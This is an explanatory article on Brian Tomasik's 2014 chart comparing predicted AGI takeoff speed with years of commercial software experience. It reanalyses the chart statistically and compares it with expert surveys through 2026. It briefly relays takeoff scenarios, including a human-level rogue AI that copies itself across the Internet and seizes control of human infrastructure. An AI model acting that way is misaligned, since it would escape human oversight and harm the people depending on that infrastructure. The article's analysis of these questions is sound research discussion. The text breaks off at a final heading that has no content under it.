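# Brian Tomasik's chart of AGI takeoff predictions and years in commercial software

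## What Tomasik asked and how he made the chart

In 2014 Brian Tomasik, a writer on reducing suffering and a former Microsoft software engineer, published a chart of predictions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can do. He posted it with his sources on his website, Reducing Suffering. The chart plots named people by how suddenly they expected AGI to surpass human ability and roughly how many years they had worked on commercial software. With some exceptions, those with more years in the industry expected a more gradual change.

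### Hard and soft takeoff

Writers on AI use "takeoff" to mean the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. *AI Takeoff*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, defines the end point as a system that is superintelligent and able to control the fate of civilization. For Tomasik, a hard takeoff, or "foom" in slang, is too fast for anyone else to respond or compete. A soft takeoff is gradual, so society adapts along the way and several projects can stay competitive.

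No fixed number of months or years separates a hard takeoff from a soft one. On the LessWrong page, a soft takeoff can take years or decades, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known defender of the hard view, has spoken of weeks or hours. Some forecasts fall in between. Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher, expects a "semi-hard" takeoff lasting a few years. Tomasik concedes that the distinction is a matter of degree.

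The definitions also combine how fast AI advances with how concentrated that progress is. In a longer essay from the same year, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2014), Tomasik describes a hard takeoff as one machine, or one group of machines, rising quickly to superintelligence without help from the rest of the world. In a soft takeoff, AI transforms society as a whole in a more continuous and distributed way. Speed and concentration usually go together, but Tomasik mentions cases where they don't. A government might keep AI research secret, as in the Manhattan Project, and still advance only in small steps. Or digital minds might work so quickly that progress is very fast in calendar time, but be so widespread in society that no one project pulls ahead. Neither case has an obvious place on an axis from soft to hard.

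People often confuse hard takeoff with an "intelligence explosion", the accelerating improvement that results when AI systems do the work of improving AI. The statistician I. J. Good proposed the idea in 1965. An intelligence explosion can be slower than a hard takeoff. Goertzel, for example, thinks an explosion is probable but a takeoff in five minutes is pretty unlikely.

### Why the speed mattered in 2014

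For people who wanted to influence how AI turned out, the speed of takeoff determined whom they should talk to. In his Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Tomasik asks whether control over the outcome will sit mainly with the few developers of a "seed AI", a system built to improve itself, or whether society at large will shape it. If the developers will have control, an altruist should try to reach a small circle of AI experts, or perhaps the generals and executives above them. If society will shape the outcome, governance and social dynamics matter a great deal, and so do people with no technical training.

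Takeoff speed also affects how much warning society would have. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, two Oxford researchers, argued that hard-takeoff scenarios may deserve extra attention even from people who think them less likely, because society would have the least warning and the fewest people working on the problem. Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, added that in a slow takeoff, better solutions would appear along the way and make most early preparations obsolete. Tomasik accepted part of this but replied that early ideas can remain influential for decades (he cites the Terminator films' continuing influence on press coverage of AI), that some fundamental results don't go out of date, and that a hard takeoff might be too improbable to take priority. Someone deciding where to work or donate therefore needed at least a rough probability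 for each kind of takeoff.

People had already been arguing over those probabilities for several years. In late 2008 Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and the economist Robin Hanson debated in a long series of blog posts whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own capabilities very quickly. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects those posts and a transcript of a live rematch from 2011. Yudkowsky thought a fast, local jump likely, and Bostrom's book supported that view. Hanson doubted that a small team could get so far ahead of everyone else, since most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. J. Storrs Hall, who writes on AI and nanotechnology, held that a self-improving AI would have to outpace the entire world economy and would do better to specialize and trade with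 it. Ramez Naam, a novelist who had spent 13 years at Microsoft, pointed out that companies such as Intel already use computers to design better computers, and that this has produced steady rather than explosive progress. The dispute continued after Tomasik made the chart. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano took over the gradualist side from Hanson with a post in 2018, though he still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

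### Tomasik's own change of view

Tomasik included himself on the chart. According to his short biography, he earned a computer science degree in 2009 and then worked at Microsoft until 2013, improving the relevance of Bing's search results. That year he also helped start the think tank now called the Center on Long-Term Risk.

Tomasik had followed Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's work since 2006. He says he leaned towards Yudkowsky's picture of AI for a long time because he respected Yudkowsky's opinions and hadn't thought very hard about the details. In early 2014 a friend challenged this view, arguing that computing power is a severe limit on human-level minds, so advances would come slowly and spread through society instead of staying with one team of developers. Tomasik then read more, much of it from outside LessWrong, and came to find a soft takeoff pretty likely, though he still thought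 nobody should rule out a hard one.

Tomasik had finished his four years at Microsoft before he changed his mind. By his account, he did so because of a friend's argument about hardware and some further reading. His own case is therefore not a clear example of software work turning someone into a gradualist, though the work may have made him more receptive. In the longer essay, he does appeal to experience when he says that machine-learning algorithms matter less than the data people train them on.

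### How he put the chart together

Among a few people Tomasik knew of, those with more industry experience seemed to believe less in a hard takeoff. He drew the graph because he expected to see that correlation. When readers questioned him about it, he said so and added that he wouldn't have graphed a comparison from which he expected to learn little. The chart was therefore not a blind test of the idea, which limits how much the pattern can prove.

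Tomasik added other people to the chart if he could clearly identify both their view on takeoff and their years in industry. This excluded two obvious candidates, Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil. Tomasik couldn't tell whether Vinge, a science-fiction writer and computer scientist, had worked on commercial software, or for how long. He suspected that Vinge would not fit the trend. He left out Kurzweil, the author of *The Singularity Is Near*, because he didn't know where to put him between hard and soft.

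Tomasik placed people on the takeoff axis mostly by reading their blog posts, books and interviews, but a few people helped. Mark Waser, a software developer, told Tomasik by private email where to put his point, and the novelist William Hertling confirmed his own position the same way. Most of the other positions are Tomasik's interpretations of statements people had made for different purposes, some much vaguer than others.

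Tomasik's chart is a survey only in a loose sense, because he sent out no questionnaire and the people on it never answered the same question in the same terms.

Tomasik estimated each person's years of experience from biographies, professional profiles and what people had written about their own careers. He calls the figures rough estimates from "a cursory investigation". They count experience up to 2014, and several needed a judgement call because founders and executives don't spend all their time on software. He wasn't sure whether managing software projects should count, but thought it arguably should, since he hoped to measure how well a person understood the complexity of building software and the time it takes. Bill Gates spent 33 years at Microsoft, but largely on business, so Tomasik counted about 20 and said the choice was arbitrary.

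Tomasik kept revising the chart, which had 16 people in an early version. The list of sources now has 23 names, and at least one entry dates from mid-2015 or later. In 2019 the AI researcher Richard Loosemore wrote to say that he belonged at about the same takeoff speed as Goertzel, and that he had 32 years of commercial experience by 2014, not 28. Tomasik moved Loosemore's point on both axes. He also asked readers to send corrections and new data points, "possibly including yourself".

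The Reducing Suffering essay also refers readers to Wikipedia's "Hard vs. soft takeoff" section for several people's views. Tomasik contributed to that section. In the longer essay, he says he added material on the subject to Wikipedia, where more people would read it, instead of extending his own text. Readers who follow the link may therefore be reading his writing again, at least in part, so the section shouldn't count as an independent source. The overlap matters little, because he was open about it and gives separate sources for the people on the chart.

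### Why commercial software, and which stretch of time

Tomasik used years of commercial experience as a stand-in for the contrast that interested him, between people who build concrete, working systems, whether at a university or in a company, and people who analyze AI scenarios with mathematics or philosophy. Deciding who counts as a builder takes a lot of judgement, while years in industry can be looked up. He says he chose a more objective variable "at the expense of being less relevant". He also gives a reason he calls weak, that academics don't always write software to be robust, to scale up or to survive heavy use by real customers, though projects vary a great deal. He suggested that someone try a version of the chart that also counted academic computer science, or engineering of any kind. He doubted that software experience beyond the first few years adds much insight, in which case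 the difference between 10 and 30 years on the chart may mean very little.

The takeoff axis shows how quickly people expected AGI to go from human level to far beyond it, which is separate from when they expected human-level AGI to arrive. A person can expect a long wait for human-level AGI and then a short takeoff. Bostrom, for example, allowed that human-level AGI might be up to a century away but thought that superhuman AGI would probably follow soon after. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy likewise expected gradual progress up to the human level and a hard takeoff from there.

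Tomasik could not always treat the two intervals separately. He found no statement by Elon Musk about the second interval, only a prediction of human-level AGI within a few years and a good deal of worry about what would come next. "In the absence of further information", he assumed that Musk expected a hard takeoff too.

### What he wanted from it

Tomasik says he made the chart in a few hours, drawing on what he already knew, and he calls it "not particularly trustworthy". He computed no statistics from the points, which he says would have required him to be more selective about whom he included. He wanted a "transparent presentation of many anecdotes", so he put a name on every point to let readers decide whose opinions to trust and whose to ignore. He also says the comparison can't show which side is right, since people with long experience in commercial software may be less inclined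 to think about the big picture.

Tomasik's most important caveat, by his own account, is that no one should conclude from the chart that AGI risk is unimportant. He thought that shaping the course of AGI was arguably the most important way for altruists to make a difference, whatever the takeoff speed, and he hoped that discussing speed would help them do it better. He added that if a soft takeoff is more likely, saying so openly might spare the field a reputation for false alarms. A rogue AI can also take off slowly. In the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, he describes an AI with only human-level intelligence that spreads copies of itself over the Internet and takes control of human infrastructure. He found such scenarios more plausible than a superintelligence that rapidly improves itself.

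## The people on the chart and how strong the pattern is

Tomasik showed the takeoff positions only as points in an image, so the text of the Reducing Suffering essay doesn't give exact values. For most people, though, the text includes a quotation or short description, which the table below uses. Where an entry has only a link, the table uses views the person has stated elsewhere or marks the view as unclear. The last column is this reference's own rough coding, not Tomasik's.

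| Person | Commercial software experience by 2014 | View on takeoff | Rough coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom | None found | Superhuman AGI soon after human level | Hard |
| Nikola Danaylov, podcaster | None found | Soft takeoff more likely | Soft |
| Paul Christiano | Still a graduate student | Sudden jump to superhuman AI very unlikely | Soft |
| Roman Yampolskiy | A little, no figure | Soft up to human level, hard after it | Hard |
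| Max Tegmark, physicist | Sold a word processor and a game while at school | "Hours or seconds" | Hard |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | About 2.5 years | Fast, local jump | Hard |
| Robin Hanson | At least 3 years | Doubts "foom" | Soft |
| Elon Musk | A few years | No direct statement; Tomasik inferred hard | Hard |
| Brian Tomasik | 4 years | Soft takeoff pretty likely | Soft |
| Sam Altman, technology investor, later head of OpenAI | 7 years by 2015, plus "a few more" | Could "go vertical" or be gradual | Set aside |
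| Peter McCluskey, blogger | No figure; many software projects | Link only | Set aside |
| Eric Baum, AI researcher | Somewhat under 15 years | Slow takeoff, by McCluskey's account | Soft |
| Ben Goertzel | Over 10 years | "Semi-hard", over a few years | Set aside |
| Ramez Naam | 13 years | Steady progress, no sudden ascent | Soft |
| J. Storrs Hall | About 16 years | An AI would do better to specialize and trade | Soft |
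| William Hertling | 19 years | Quoted on when, not how fast | Set aside |
| Bill Gates | About 20 years, cut from 33 | Extremely powerful very quickly | Hard |
| Matt Mahoney, programmer | 30 years | Decades of effort, no shortcut | Soft |
| Peter Rothman, software developer | 30 years | Link only | Set aside |
| Mark Waser | 31 years | Gave his position by private email | Set aside |
| Richard Loosemore | 32 years | Same speed as Goertzel, since 2019 | Set aside |
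| Monica Anderson, AI researcher | Up to 34 years | "Godlike" AI impossible | Soft |
| Dean Horak, software developer | 37 years | AGI arrives step by step and merges with people | Soft |

### Entries open to dispute

Musk's entry is the weakest of those coded as predicting a hard takeoff. Tomasik inferred Musk's view, and he didn't know how much of Musk's time at Zip2 and X.com, two early web companies, had gone into software. Gates's entry is based partly on Musk's. Tomasik describes Gates as disagreeing little with Musk or Bostrom, and as expecting AGI to become very powerful very quickly once people work out how to build it. Tomasik adds that Gates has said little about takeoff speed itself.

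Goertzel's position changed between 2010 and 2014. In 2010 he said a hard takeoff was possible, though he couldn't estimate the odds, but very unlikely before a system had clearly reached the level of a highly intelligent human. A year later he wrote that systems built on OpenCog, his own AGI design, very likely had the properties needed for a hard takeoff. By 2014 he had settled on a "semi-hard" takeoff that would last a few years and involve many people and institutions.

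Loosemore had written with Goertzel that an intelligence explosion was probable, and had told Tomasik in conversation that he expected a rapid process. When Loosemore looked at his point on the chart in 2019, he asked Tomasik to change both the speed and the years. As far as the essay records, Hertling is the only other person who checked a position Tomasik had already given him, and he found it accurate. Two checks are too few to estimate an error rate, but Loosemore's correction is a reason to treat the unchecked points with some caution.

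The veterans coded soft raise a different problem, because some of them were answering another question. Horak describes machines merging with people on the way up to human-level intelligence, whereas the chart is about what happens afterwards. Mahoney's estimate, $1 quadrillion or decades of global effort, is the cost of automating all the work people get paid for. He does also reject recursive self-improvement as a shortcut, which bears directly on takeoff. Anderson thinks machines at or below human level are easy and imminent but that seriously superhuman AI of the logic-based kind is impossible. Strictly, she expects no takeoff at all. And Baum's view reached the chart second-hand, through McCluskey's reading of what Tomasik thinks was Baum's 2004 book *What Is Thought?*

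### A rough test

Setting aside the seven people whose views are intermediate, undecided or unclear leaves 16. Dividing them at ten years of experience gives this:

| | Hard | Soft |
|---|---|---|
| Under ten years | 5 | 4 |
| Ten years or more | 1 | 6 |

The less experienced people split almost evenly. The pattern comes from the veterans, of whom only Gates expects a hard takeoff. Having a few years of experience rather than almost none makes no visible difference, since Yudkowsky and Musk expect a hard takeoff while Hanson and Tomasik expect a soft one.

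Fisher's exact test gives the chance of a split at least this lopsided if experience and opinion were unrelated, keeping the row and column totals fixed. There are 8,008 ways to choose which six of the 16 people hold the hard view, and in 966 of them, at least five of the six have under ten years of experience. The p-value is therefore about 0.12 (966/8,008). This one-sided version of the test counts only splits in the direction Tomasik expected. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant only if the p-value is below 0.05.

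The answer moves a good deal when one or two codings change:

| Change to the coding | Under ten years, hard–soft | Ten years or more, hard–soft | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5–4 | 1–6 | 0.12 |
| Leave out Musk | 4–4 | 1–6 | 0.18 |
| Count Baum as under ten years | 5–5 | 1–5 | 0.22 |
| Leave out Horak and Anderson | 5–4 | 1–4 | 0.24 |
| Count Goertzel and Loosemore as hard | 5–4 | 3–6 | 0.32 |
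| Count Goertzel and Loosemore as soft | 5–4 | 1–8 | 0.07 |
| Leave out Gates | 5–4 | 0–6 | 0.04 |

Each of these changes is defensible, so someone could choose among them to get the result they wanted. Dropping Gates is reasonable because he has hardly addressed takeoff speed, and it gives a significant result, with a p-value of 0.04. Counting a takeoff that lasts a few years as hard makes the pattern disappear, and Tomasik's definition of a hard takeoff doesn't settle whether it should count.

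Strictly speaking, none of these numbers is a valid p-value for any group beyond the people on the chart. A p-value compares the observed result with what chance alone would produce in repeated random samples from the same population. Hirschauer, Grüner and colleagues explain in *Can p-values be meaningfully interpreted without random sampling?* (2020) that this comparison is meaningless without a random sample, unless the departure from random sampling demonstrably doesn't matter or researchers can correct for it. Neither exception applies here, because Tomasik used the people whose views he knew best, and there is no register of everyone with an opinion on takeoff against which to check or reweight his choices.

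A longer list put together the same way wouldn't solve this, because a larger sample reduces random error but not bias in how people get onto the list. Hirschauer and colleagues note that random assignment in an experiment can also make a p-value meaningful, but Naam's 13 years at Microsoft weren't randomly assigned. The result therefore only describes these 16 people. If their opinions were shuffled among them at random, about one shuffle in eight would give a pattern as strong as the real one.

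### The objections on LessWrong

Readers on the forum LessWrong raised the sampling problem when the chart had 16 people (not the same 16 as in the test above). One critic said these were surely not the only people who had published a considered opinion on takeoff. The critic expected strong selection biases and didn't find the correlation very interesting without an analysis of why each person held their view.

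Tomasik agreed that there was some "multiple hypothesis testing" involved, since a hunch had led him to this comparison and not another. If someone checks a group like this for five unrelated traits, each with a 12% chance of lining up this well with opinion by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.88⁵, or about 47%. Tomasik didn't test a series of traits in this way, as far as he says. But his hunch came from a few striking examples he already knew, and if he then put those people on the chart, as seems likely, the examples that suggested the idea also count as evidence for it. A cleaner test would have used only the people he added later, but he didn't say which ones those were.

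In his defence, Tomasik said his rule for adding people didn't depend on whether they fitted the trend. That answers the charge that he picked people to suit the trend, but it doesn't address how he came to know of them. A software developer who agrees with Yudkowsky has little reason to write an essay repeating him, while one who disagrees may write a rebuttal and become known for it. Naam is on the chart because of two sceptical essays, one titled *The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears*. If developers on one side publish more often than those on the other, someone honestly compiling published views could find Tomasik's pattern even if developers in general were no more likely to expect a soft takeoff than anyone else.

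Another reader thought that the forum was too quick to dismiss the chart, perhaps because many of its members favoured a hard takeoff. The reader asked whether a theory of the brain would deserve more scrutiny if belief in it fell as years of work in neuroscience rose. The critic said it would, if the trend were real, but that 16 neuroscientists out of thousands, selected in some unexplained way, wouldn't establish one. The critic thought the pattern was most likely an accident in a very small sample, though the pollster's bias in choosing respondents might also explain it. The reader conceded the point, which left little disagreement between them.

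### Age and community

Even a real trend might have nothing to do with writing software. Anyone with 30 years in the industry is probably at least 50, and a recent graduate can't have more than a few years, so a chart of experience is largely also a chart of age. A LessWrong user called imuli plotted the takeoff positions against birth year. The first attempt, covering nine people whose birth years turned up on the first page of a Google search, showed "a pretty clear correlation", with younger people expecting harder takeoffs. When imuli added people whose birth years were harder to find, the trend became less striking. The better-known people showed a stronger pattern than the larger group did, which is a small demonstration of the critic's point.

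A few people on the chart could in principle help to separate age from experience, but their cases support different conclusions. Hanson was already working at Lockheed's AI centre in 1984, but he has only a short commercial record and doubts that AI will go foom, so age explains his view better than experience does. Neither age nor experience explains the views of Christiano, who was a graduate student with no commercial record and expected gradual progress, or Gates, an industry veteran who expects a fast change. Tomasik suggested following the same people over time, which would help to distinguish generational differences from the effects of growing older. Another commenter thought that with so few people, the only comparisons worth making were of the same person at different times. The only case Tomasik offered was his own change of mind, which came after he had left Microsoft.

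The other rival explanation is that people's predictions depend on the community they belong to. Tomasik himself made a table of "two conflicting camps" among futurists. One column has MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, and the other has Humanity+ and other transhumanist organizations, whose members want to use technology to extend human abilities. He wrote that people in the MIRI camp tend to give a hard takeoff a relatively high probability, think AGI is very likely to harm people, and admire elegant mathematics, and that they are mostly in their 20s and 30s. The transhumanists tend to expect a soft takeoff and less harm, are more impressed by messy, complex systems, and include more people in their 40s and 50s.

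Tomasik warns that these traits only tend to cluster. But if they do, a person's opinion on takeoff may come from the people they read and talk to, and their years in software may be a by-product of which camp they belong to. Each camp often thought the other was badly mistaken about AGI and sometimes harmful. MIRI feared that the transhumanists would speed up AGI, and the transhumanists feared that MIRI would turn the public against AGI researchers. Opinions are therefore likely to have spread more within each camp than between them. Tomasik thought that both camps had blind spots and that each should move some way towards the other's view.

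Tomasik's own change of mind fits this explanation fairly well, since it came as he read more from outside LessWrong.

Shared influences also mean that the chart has fewer independent opinions than names. In the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Tomasik says that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* set off a wave of discussion of AI risk by Musk, Gates and others. Bostrom, Musk and Gates are half of the six people coded as hard. On the other side, Tomasik quotes Hanson and Christiano with approval in the same essay, and he calls Hall's argument about outpacing the world economy one of the more convincing against foom. Fisher's test treats all of them as separate observations. Telling the explanations apart would require something like a comparison of programmers and philosophers of the same age in the same organization, which isn't possible with 16 scattered public figures.

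### Musk and Goertzel

Mark Friedenbach, a commenter on LessWrong, objected to the experience axis itself. He felt that something was badly wrong with a chart that put Musk on the inexperienced side and Goertzel on the experienced side. He considered Musk a more reliable judge of how long engineering projects take, because Musk's unpopular bets on payments, solar power, electric cars and spaceflight had turned out well. Goertzel had founded AI companies, Webmind and Novamente, based on his own forecasts of where the technology was going, and Friedenbach judged them failures as businesses. He still counted Goertzel among the AGI researchers he most respected. He thought that Webmind's plans around 2000 looked a lot like what Google later became, and that Goertzel was right about the direction but wrong about the timing and execution.

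Tomasik said it was a good point and added it to his essay. He thought he might agree about timelines, since Goertzel expected AGI "way too soon", but he also thought that Goertzel understood cognition better than Musk did. The exchange involves at least two skills, judging how long a hard project will take and understanding how minds work. Years in software are a poor measure of either, because they don't show whether someone was good at the work or whether their forecasts came true. It is also unclear whether a record of delivering cars and rockets helps much in predicting how an AI would develop once it had passed human level, which nobody in 2014 had any practice doing.

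Tomasik thought that managing software projects should arguably count as experience, and a similar case could be made for managing rocket projects. If the chart counted engineering of any kind, Musk would move to the experienced side, because he had run SpaceX for 12 years by 2014. The less experienced group would then have four hard and four soft takeoff predictions, the veterans would have two hard and six soft, and the p-value in the rough test above would rise from 0.12 to 0.30.

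## What surveys of AI researchers found

A survey that asked a defined group of experts one question would avoid several of the chart's problems. In the Reducing Suffering essay, Tomasik calls for statistically valid data of this kind and compares his chart with a survey by the philosopher Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, who also appears on the chart.

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to 549 people in 2012 and 2013 and received 170 replies. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. They avoided terms such as "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence", which might have tied the questionnaire to a particular camp.

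For a question on takeoff, respondents estimated how likely machines would be, once HLMI existed, to greatly surpass every human in most professions within 2 years and within 30 years. The median answers were 10% and 75%. Most respondents therefore thought a two-year takeoff unlikely, but the question doesn't cleanly separate the two sides of the debate. Yudkowsky's takeoff of hours or weeks and one of 20 months would both count as "within 2 years", while Goertzel's "few years" falls between the two cut-offs.

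### Tomasik's estimate of the hard-takeoff minority

Tomasik wanted to know how many respondents took a fast takeoff seriously, but he had only summary figures. For the two-year question, the mean answer was 19% and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers spread, was 24 percentage points. One standard deviation above the mean is 43%. In a normal distribution (the symmetrical bell curve), 15.9% of values lie above that point, so he inferred that about 16% of respondents gave a two-year takeoff more than a 43% chance. He concluded that respondents' views largely matched his chart, or leaned even further towards a soft takeoff.

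He warned that the answers "probably weren't" normally distributed, and they can't have been. A normal distribution with this mean and spread would put about 21% of the answers below zero, but the lowest answer respondents could choose was 0%. Its median would also equal its mean of 19%, but the actual median was 10%. Many respondents must have given low answers, and a smaller number much higher ones.

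The 16% may still be close to correct. A beta distribution, which stays between 0% and 100% and can be lopsided, puts about 17% of answers above 43% if it has the same mean and standard deviation. Its median is about 8%, close to the actual median. Many other curves would also fit, but readers can check the actual share in the anonymized answers that Müller and Bostrom posted online.

The choice of 43% is a bigger weakness. The figure is only the mean plus one standard deviation, and someone who gives a two-year takeoff a 43% chance still thinks it less likely than not. Tomasik's chart shows which kind of takeoff people expected, so the two proportions don't measure the same thing.

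### Differences between the four groups

Tomasik used only the combined results. Müller and Bostrom also published medians for each of the four groups they surveyed, which are more relevant to his idea about builders and theorists.

| Group | Replies | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 10% | 60% |
| Attendees of two AGI conferences in 2012 | 72 of 111 | 15% | 90% |
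| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 5% | 50% |

The Greek researchers and the most-cited authors fit Tomasik's pattern. Both groups work mainly on technical AI, and both gave lower probabilities than respondents from the philosophy conference, most of whom did no technical work. But the differences are modest, and the two technical groups together gave only 55 replies. Age may also explain some of the gap, since Müller and Bostrom describe the most-cited authors as senior and older than the average academic.

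Attendees of the AGI conferences did not fit the pattern. The vast majority did technical work, yet they gave the highest probabilities. They also supplied 42% of the replies, which helps explain why the combined 30-year median is 75% when no other group's median was above 60%. Their answers are roughly consistent with Goertzel's "semi-hard" takeoff, which implies a fairly low probability for 2 years and a very high one for 30.

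Tomasik's idea could still hold if the AGI attendees counted as theorists. Müller and Bostrom do group them with the philosophers as "theoretical" when discussing whether superintelligence would be good or bad for humanity, although they had said that most of the AGI attendees do technical work. Attendees of the philosophy and AGI conferences gave an existential catastrophe average probabilities of 18% and 24%, while the Greek researchers and most-cited authors gave it 6% and 8%. But the AGI attendees shared a commitment to pursuing general intelligence directly, so people's community explains their answers at least as well as whether they built things.

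People also chose whether to reply, and response rates varied widely. Among attendees of the conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organized or hosted, 49% and 65% answered, compared with 10% of the Greek association. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, refused to take part in what he called "such a biased questionnaire". To check for bias, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who hadn't replied and got three responses. Those three gave no sign that non-respondents expected HLMI later, but three people are too few to show much, and the check covered only arrival dates.

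On the questionnaire, respondents also rated their own expertise in technical AI work from 0 to 9 and named their main academic discipline, which is closer to the information Tomasik wanted. Müller and Bostrom didn't publish the takeoff answers broken down by either measure. Such a breakdown would compare builders with theorists better than the group averages do, but it still wouldn't measure commercial experience.

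### The 2023 survey of published researchers

A much larger survey asked nearly the same takeoff question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues in October 2025, reports the answers of 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues. They answered in October 2023, before the progress of the last three years. About 15% of the researchers contacted took part, and most were paid $50 or the equivalent.

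The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans in all professions within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within 30 years. Müller and Bostrom also found 10% for two years, as did Grace's team in its 2016 and 2022 surveys. But the two groups define HLMI differently. Grace and colleagues require unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a much higher bar than Müller and Bostrom's requirement that machines do most jobs as well as a typical person.

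Other participants considered the argument that an intelligence explosion could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years, and their median answer was that it had an "even chance" of being broadly correct. A third group estimated how likely a dramatic increase in the worldwide rate of technological progress was after HLMI, and the medians were 20% within two years and 80% within 30. According to AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey, each participant received only one of these three questions. The 10% and the "even chance" therefore came from different people judging different events. Many researchers could think explosive progress quite possible and still doubt that vastly superhuman AI would arrive within two years.

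Grace and colleagues also divided 208 respondents into four groups by how long they had worked in their field, and found no significant difference in when the groups expected HLMI. How many citations a respondent had made no significant difference either. This is the closest a large survey has come to testing Tomasik's pattern, and the results do not support it.

This is a weak test, though. Each of the four groups had 36 to 65 members, so the test could have missed a moderate effect. More importantly, it concerns when HLMI will arrive, not takeoff speed, and one can change without the other. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the year by which respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving moved from 2060 to 2047, while the takeoff medians stayed the same.

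The survey also measured experience differently, as time in an AI research field rather than time spent on commercial software. The median respondent had worked in their area for only five years. Because the survey recruited people who had published research papers, it missed software engineers who never publish. Even among published researchers, those in industry were less likely to respond. When Grace and colleagues compared random samples of respondents and non-respondents, industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents.

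One result partly fits Tomasik's pattern, though the question was about outcomes rather than takeoff speed. Among all participants, 57.8% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome from HLMI, such as human extinction. The share was 51.4% among those with at least ten years in their field and 48.0% among those with at least 20. But these groups overlap, and the share did not fall steadily with other measures of seniority. Among participants with at least 100 citations, it was 62.3%. Grace and colleagues conclude that seniority had little effect.

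The survey also gives some reason to doubt that long experience in AI leads people to expect steady progress. When asked about the area they had worked in longest, 60% of respondents said it had advanced faster in the second half of their time there, and 17% said the first half.

### Studies from 2025 and 2026

No study from these two years appears to have compared expected takeoff speed with years of commercial software work, though several measured something close to one or the other.

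METR (2025), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, ran a pilot survey on the speed of AI progress with the Forecasting Research Institute. The 18 participants were eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", generalists with outstanding records in prediction contests. They estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in pace before 2029, so that some two-year period would bring as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The measure of progress was "effective compute", which combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms.

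The AI experts gave a threefold speed-up a median probability of 20%, and the superforecasters gave it 8%. When participants supposed that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians became 20.5% and 18%. The experts' higher initial estimate is the reverse of what someone might expect from Tomasik's chart. But there were only eight experts, and METR doesn't present them as representative of AI experts. They often specialized in forecasting rather than building software, and a threefold speed-up is far milder than a hard takeoff.

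A larger project compares professions but has published less about takeoff. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts who make monthly forecasts about AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the panel's computer scientists, economists, and industry and policy professionals showed no systematic differences in their beliefs. If commercial work strongly shaped people's expectations of AI in general, some difference between these groups would be likely. However, profession is a crude proxy for years of software experience, and those early forecasts covered AI's progress and effects, not the step from human-level to superhuman AI.

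In late 2025 the panel made forecasts about AI research itself. The highlights in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* cover benchmark scores, hiring, company valuations and data centres, but not takeoff speed. The median expert expected AI to reach 33% on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed, which is a reason for caution about expert forecasts. In spring 2026 the panel forecast when AGI would arrive. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median expert's date as 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. This date does not indicate how fast AI would advance afterwards.

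In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. People can want a slowdown for many reasons other than expecting a hard takeoff, so this result doesn't show that the researchers expect one.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), the most relevant recent study, is based on interviews with 25 of the 182 researchers invited, held in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, four had left such companies, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth. Most of the frontier-company researchers saw a fairly clear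 path to automating AI research through incremental improvements, while academics more often saw obstacles that would take conceptual breakthroughs to overcome.

If working at a frontier company counts as commercial experience, this is the opposite of Tomasik's pattern. One former frontier-company researcher attributed the difference to seeing rapid progress first-hand and watching earlier objections turn out to be wrong. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism and in which people remember decades of failed promises about AI. One PhD student said talking about an intelligence explosion could make a person look like a crackpot.

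Participants also suggested explanations other than experience. People who already believe in rapid progress may be more likely to join a frontier company, and companies that depend on investors have a reason to exaggerate. Not everyone agreed with their colleagues. One frontier-company researcher expected gradual, visible change, and one professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student.

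Field and colleagues didn't choose participants at random, and ten of the 25 came through personal contacts or recommendations. They used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to sort the transcripts into categories. Only one researcher developed the themes, so they have no measure of whether a second would have agreed. They didn't compare people by years of experience. Five of the nine academics were PhD students, while everyone from the frontier companies was a research scientist, so differences between employers may partly reflect career stage.

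## Why software experience might matter, and what AI development has shown since

The chart and the surveys cannot show whether long experience with software makes someone a better judge of takeoff. The arguments that experienced people gave are easier to assess, and AI companies have since published figures relevant to some of them.

### The case from building software

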